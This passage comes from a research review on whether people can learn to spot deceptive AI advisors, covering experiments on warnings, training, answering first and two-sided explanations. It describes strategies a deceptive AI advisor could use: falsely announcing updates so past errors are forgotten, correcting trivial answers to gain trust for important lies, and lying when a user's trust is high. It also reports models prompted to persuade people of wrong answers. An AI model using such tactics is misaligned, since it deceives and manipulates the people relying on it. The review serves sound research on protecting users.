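A false claim of an update is especially useful to a deceptive advisor because it gives people a sensible reason to disregard the past. If a developer really has replaced the model, the old errors are weaker evidence about the next answer. In the earlier example of an advisor that mixed lies with honest mistakes, a person needed about 70 decisions, on average, to become 95% sure that it was dishonest. Suppose the advisor announces an update every 30 decisions, and each time she believes it and starts again with an open mind. She would become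 that sure in only about 27% of those periods. She could protect herself by keeping the old record until the new answers had proved better, but she would then be slow to trust a real improvement.

An honest explanation can help people return to a good advisor sooner, so refusing all attempts at repair would also be a mistake. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered only partly without a message, although the AI was as accurate as it had been at the start. In *AI Apology*, a review of apologies by AI systems, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) point out that an apology can tell people what went wrong and what to expect, which lets them adjust their trust. Some honest apologies should therefore lower reliance. For example, if an advisor admits that it has been guessing at drug doses, its user has good reason to stop asking about them.

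Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology, one of which is following through on what the apology offers. For an advisor, that could mean correcting the false answer. A deceptive advisor loses almost nothing by correcting a lie that someone has already discovered, because the lie has stopped working. A correction that the advisor volunteers before anyone has questioned the answer is better evidence of honesty, since it gives up a lie that might have succeeded. Even a volunteered correction can mislead if the advisor corrects a trivial answer to gain trust for an important one.

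## Whether practice, warnings or training help people spot misleading explanations

People who catch an advisor lying can learn to distrust that advisor or to recognise misleading explanations. Distrust protects them only from the advisor they caught. Recognising misleading explanations would also protect them from new advisors, and would let them keep taking good advice from one that sometimes lies. It is hard to tell whether people have gained this skill, because those who have only become more suspicious also reject more lies.

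### How discernment differs from scepticism

Discernment is how much more often a person accepts true advice than false advice. A person who becomes more sceptical accepts less of both. The invented numbers below show the difference for two-option questions, where rejecting the advice means choosing the other answer:

| Invented example | True advice accepted | False advice accepted | Discernment | Correct per 100 if half the advice is false | Correct per 100 if one answer in twenty is false |
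|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 65 | 87.5 |
| More sceptical | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 65 | 74 |
| More discerning | 90% | 45% | 45 points | 72.5 | 88.3 |

The sceptical person and the discerning person believe equally few lies, so an experiment that tests only false advice cannot distinguish them. Scepticism, like the constant suspicion discussed earlier, does badly when lies are rare. Here it reduces correct answers by 13.5 per hundred. Even discernment adds less than one correct answer per hundred when lies are rare, though it matters much more if the lies affect important decisions.

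### Whether AI persuasion weakens over ten questions

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI persuaders with human ones who earned money for succeeding. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and were rewarded for correct answers. On each question, 708 of them chatted with a persuader, which was a human for half of them and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other half. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. A second experiment used another language model, DeepSeek v3.

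People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy to 82%, and its deceptive ones lowered it to 55%.

Both language models became less persuasive over the ten questions, while human persuaders did not. Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers fell by 1.58 percentage points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the tenth. Its success with right answers fell by only 0.45 points per question, which could be chance. DeepSeek's declines were similar, at 1.29 and 0.43 points per question.

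People's agreement with Claude's false arguments fell more than three times as fast as their agreement with its true ones, which suggests that they became somewhat better at spotting false arguments. Distrust alone would probably have reduced both by similar amounts, because a person who came to ignore Claude completely would lose the 12 points that its true arguments added to her accuracy and regain the 15 points that its false arguments took away. The evidence for improvement is tentative, because Liu and colleagues did not plan these analyses in advance and the two rates of decline are imprecise.

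Another of their results looks more like distrust. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise, counting true and false arguments together. Resisting a human persuader had no such effect. Some of the drop may be because people who know more have more chances to resist a lie and need less help afterwards.

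By contrast, the students in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback kept following the AI even after rejecting its lies. The quiz takers may have responded differently because they knew more about their questions, so they could learn more about the advisor when they disagreed with it.

People may also have tired of the AI's style. Another language model counted repetitive phrasing and rhetorical devices, and found an average of 5.3 in Claude's conversations and 3.1 in those of human persuaders. But dislike of the style would not easily explain why Claude's lies lost more of their persuasiveness than its true arguments did, unless Claude wrote the two differently.

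Whatever people learned, they were still often misled. A linear fit to the results suggests that Claude got people to choose wrong answers about 39% of the time on the tenth question, while people answering alone were wrong 30% of the time. By the tenth question, participants had seen about five lies, which would take about 100 decisions with an advisor that lies on one in twenty. In Fan and colleagues' study, where participants read explanations but had no conversation, encountering one wrong answer had almost no effect on how they responded to the next.

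### Telling people to stay sceptical

The simplest protection is to tell people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this at Paderborn University with 131 people across four small experiments. Participants sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in one session. In another, they judged 216 images with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three sets of 24, then returned to 90%. The experimenters told everyone that the AI was good but could make errors. They also told roughly half the participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

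*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a more specific warning on 175 students. The students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on ten of them, all with the same mix of colours. Some students read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither.

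| Experiment and instruction | False advice accepted | True advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau: neutral | 46% | 86% |
| Peters and Scharlau: stay sceptical | 44% | 85% |
| Vicente and Matute: no accuracy figure | 29% | 99% |
| Vicente and Matute: "80% correct" | 20% | 99% |
| Vicente and Matute: "20% wrong" | 13% | 98% |

In the Paderborn experiments, telling people to stay sceptical hardly changed what they accepted. In an analysis that adjusted for how well each person had done alone, those told to be sceptical gained slightly less from correct advice. They may also have lost slightly less from incorrect advice, but that difference could be chance. Their overall performance was, if anything, a little worse.

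Participants did as well with the advice after the bad stretch as before it, so meeting many errors did not teach them to use it better. According to the paper's results and conclusion, their reported trust fell during the bad stretch and did not recover. (The abstract states that trust rose, and the sign of the published coefficient also fits a rise, so this result needs checking against the data.)

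The "20% wrong" message worked much better, more than halving the acceptance of false advice while barely affecting the acceptance of true advice. But nearly all the samples with true advice were so easy that people got them right whatever they had read, so scepticism could hardly have lowered their accuracy. The best-supported difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the later samples. The difference between the two wordings of the same accuracy could be due to chance.

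Students who saw no accuracy figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%, but they had followed the AI's false advice most often.

Vaguer warnings have had mixed results. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who read a general warning about AI errors misclassified 32% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, compared with 35% for people who read no warning and 4% for people who worked without the AI. The warning seemed to help more once people no longer had the AI, when some kept making its mistake. Error rates on such samples were then 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for people who had not, and 6% for people who had never used the AI.

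The evidence on chatbot disclaimers is also mixed. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the warnings failed. Peters and Scharlau cite two earlier studies. In one, by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to the answers. In the other, by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed in view throughout reduced over-reliance. A constant reminder may work better than one that people read once and forget, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

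### Warning people about the advisor's motives

A warning can also make people consider what a chatbot's operator has told it to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model instructed to change their views. In one experiment, they discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and in the other, they discussed one of 15 topics with xAI's Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some people read a short warning that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side.

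Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%. The effect was modest in absolute terms because views did not move far even without a warning. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the change by about 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. Some people in the second experiment also learned which way the AI would argue, but this gave no detectable extra protection.

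The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it made them wary of persuasion in particular. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the warning helped people tell accurate advice from misleading advice. The AI was always trying to persuade, the experiments had no condition in which it gave accurate advice, and many of the political questions had no correct answer. Orchinik and Rand call for research on ways to resist manipulative AI while keeping the benefit of accurate AI.

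*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings shown during a conversation. In the study, 488 people sought advice from a language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics in the AI's messages, such as flattery or appeals to authority, highlighted the wording, and explained what hidden incentive each tactic might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less toward the AI's objective. In earlier interviews, one user of a prototype described a feeling that the AI "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

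This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the interface labelled the tactics for people, so the result does not show whether they would spot them later without labels. The advisor was also manipulative in both groups, so the main result cannot show how labels affect the acceptance of good advice. An honest advisor may also cite an authority, and a label on that message could make people less willing to accept a true answer.

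### Practice with examples and corrections

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct way to teach the skill. The study randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings. The fullest briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. People who received it also practised identifying the strategies in three claims, with feedback, and read a reminder that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims, from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and the other 13 were false claims written by GPT-4o.

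The main measure was discernment, the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing raised discernment by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was 0.42 points for claims on topics people found unfamiliar and 0.04 for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was about 5.1 in all five groups, so the training did not make people more cynical. The gain on unfamiliar claims matters most for advice, but three practice examples evidently do not make a large difference.

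The reminder that tactics do not prove falsehood may be important. Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models that rated claims as simulated survey respondents. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the strategies without the reminder, its discernment fell by half because it accepted fewer true claims. With the reminder, its discernment more than doubled. People who learned the strategies alone did not show the same drop. But Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis which found that games that teach people about manipulation made them more sceptical without improving their discernment.

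People taught about persuasion tactics may also miss many deceptive explanations, since the most persuasive ones in Fan and colleagues' study read like neutral expert advice. In the earlier example about vaccine production and the climate, the conclusion does not follow, but the explanation uses no obvious tactic. None of the experiments above trained people to find this kind of faulty reasoning in an AI advisor's explanations and then tested them on new honest and deceptive ones.

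Longer training does not guarantee protection either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians given suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the programme may still have made the physicians less vulnerable.

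### Answering first and slowing down

Another idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice, so that they can compare the two. Danry and colleagues and Jones and colleagues had every participant do this, and so did *Adjust for Trust*. Without a group that saw the advice straight away, these experiments cannot show how answering first affects whether people accept true or false advice. Answering first is not enough on its own, because many of Jones and colleagues' students still gave up correct answers that they had been almost certain of. People who were very sure of an answer resisted lies more than true advice, so committing first may help most when someone already knows the subject.

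There is some evidence that a pause before the final answer may help people reject false advice. In one experiment in *Adjust for Trust*, people answered 30 school science questions with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after seeing each result. When their trust was above 8, some had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. They accepted less false advice and made more accurate decisions than people who did not have to wait. The combined rate of accepting false advice and rejecting true advice also fell, so the pause did more than make them reject advice more often. When trust was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

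### Giving reasons on both sides

A deceptive explanation normally gives only reasons to accept an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct without a direct way to verify them. The model's reasoning, summaries of that reasoning and explanations written afterwards could all make wrong answers harder to detect. Explanations that gave both the merits and the faults of an answer produced the least false trust while keeping detection accuracy high, which is closer to discernment than a fall in trust alone.

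In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. In the main experiments, the researchers therefore showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8.

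They tested both together with a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions. Each group had 30 people. The reliance figures cover only questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| Trust before the decision | Measure | No adaptation | Adapted explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | True advice accepted | 35% | 56% |
| Above 8 | False advice accepted | 56% | 42% |
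| Below 5 or above 8 | Discernment | 17 points | 32 points |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final answers correct | 58% | 68% |

(The discernment row follows from the published rates of accepting false advice and rejecting true advice.)

Discernment nearly doubled at these extremes of trust. This is the clearest improvement among the experiments with language models, though it is small in scale. The timing of explanations seems to matter as well as their content. In the tests with a simulated AI, explanations helped less when they appeared on every question, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

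The method needs an honest counter-explanation and an up-to-date measure of trust, neither of which a deceptive advisor would readily provide. The counter-explanation would have to come from a separate system if the advisor was trying to make people believe its lies. Participants in the experiments reported their trust after every decision, just after seeing the correct answer. When the researchers tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, they identified moments of high and low trust poorly. They also warn against using such information to manipulate people. An advisor with access to it could lie when someone's trust was high.
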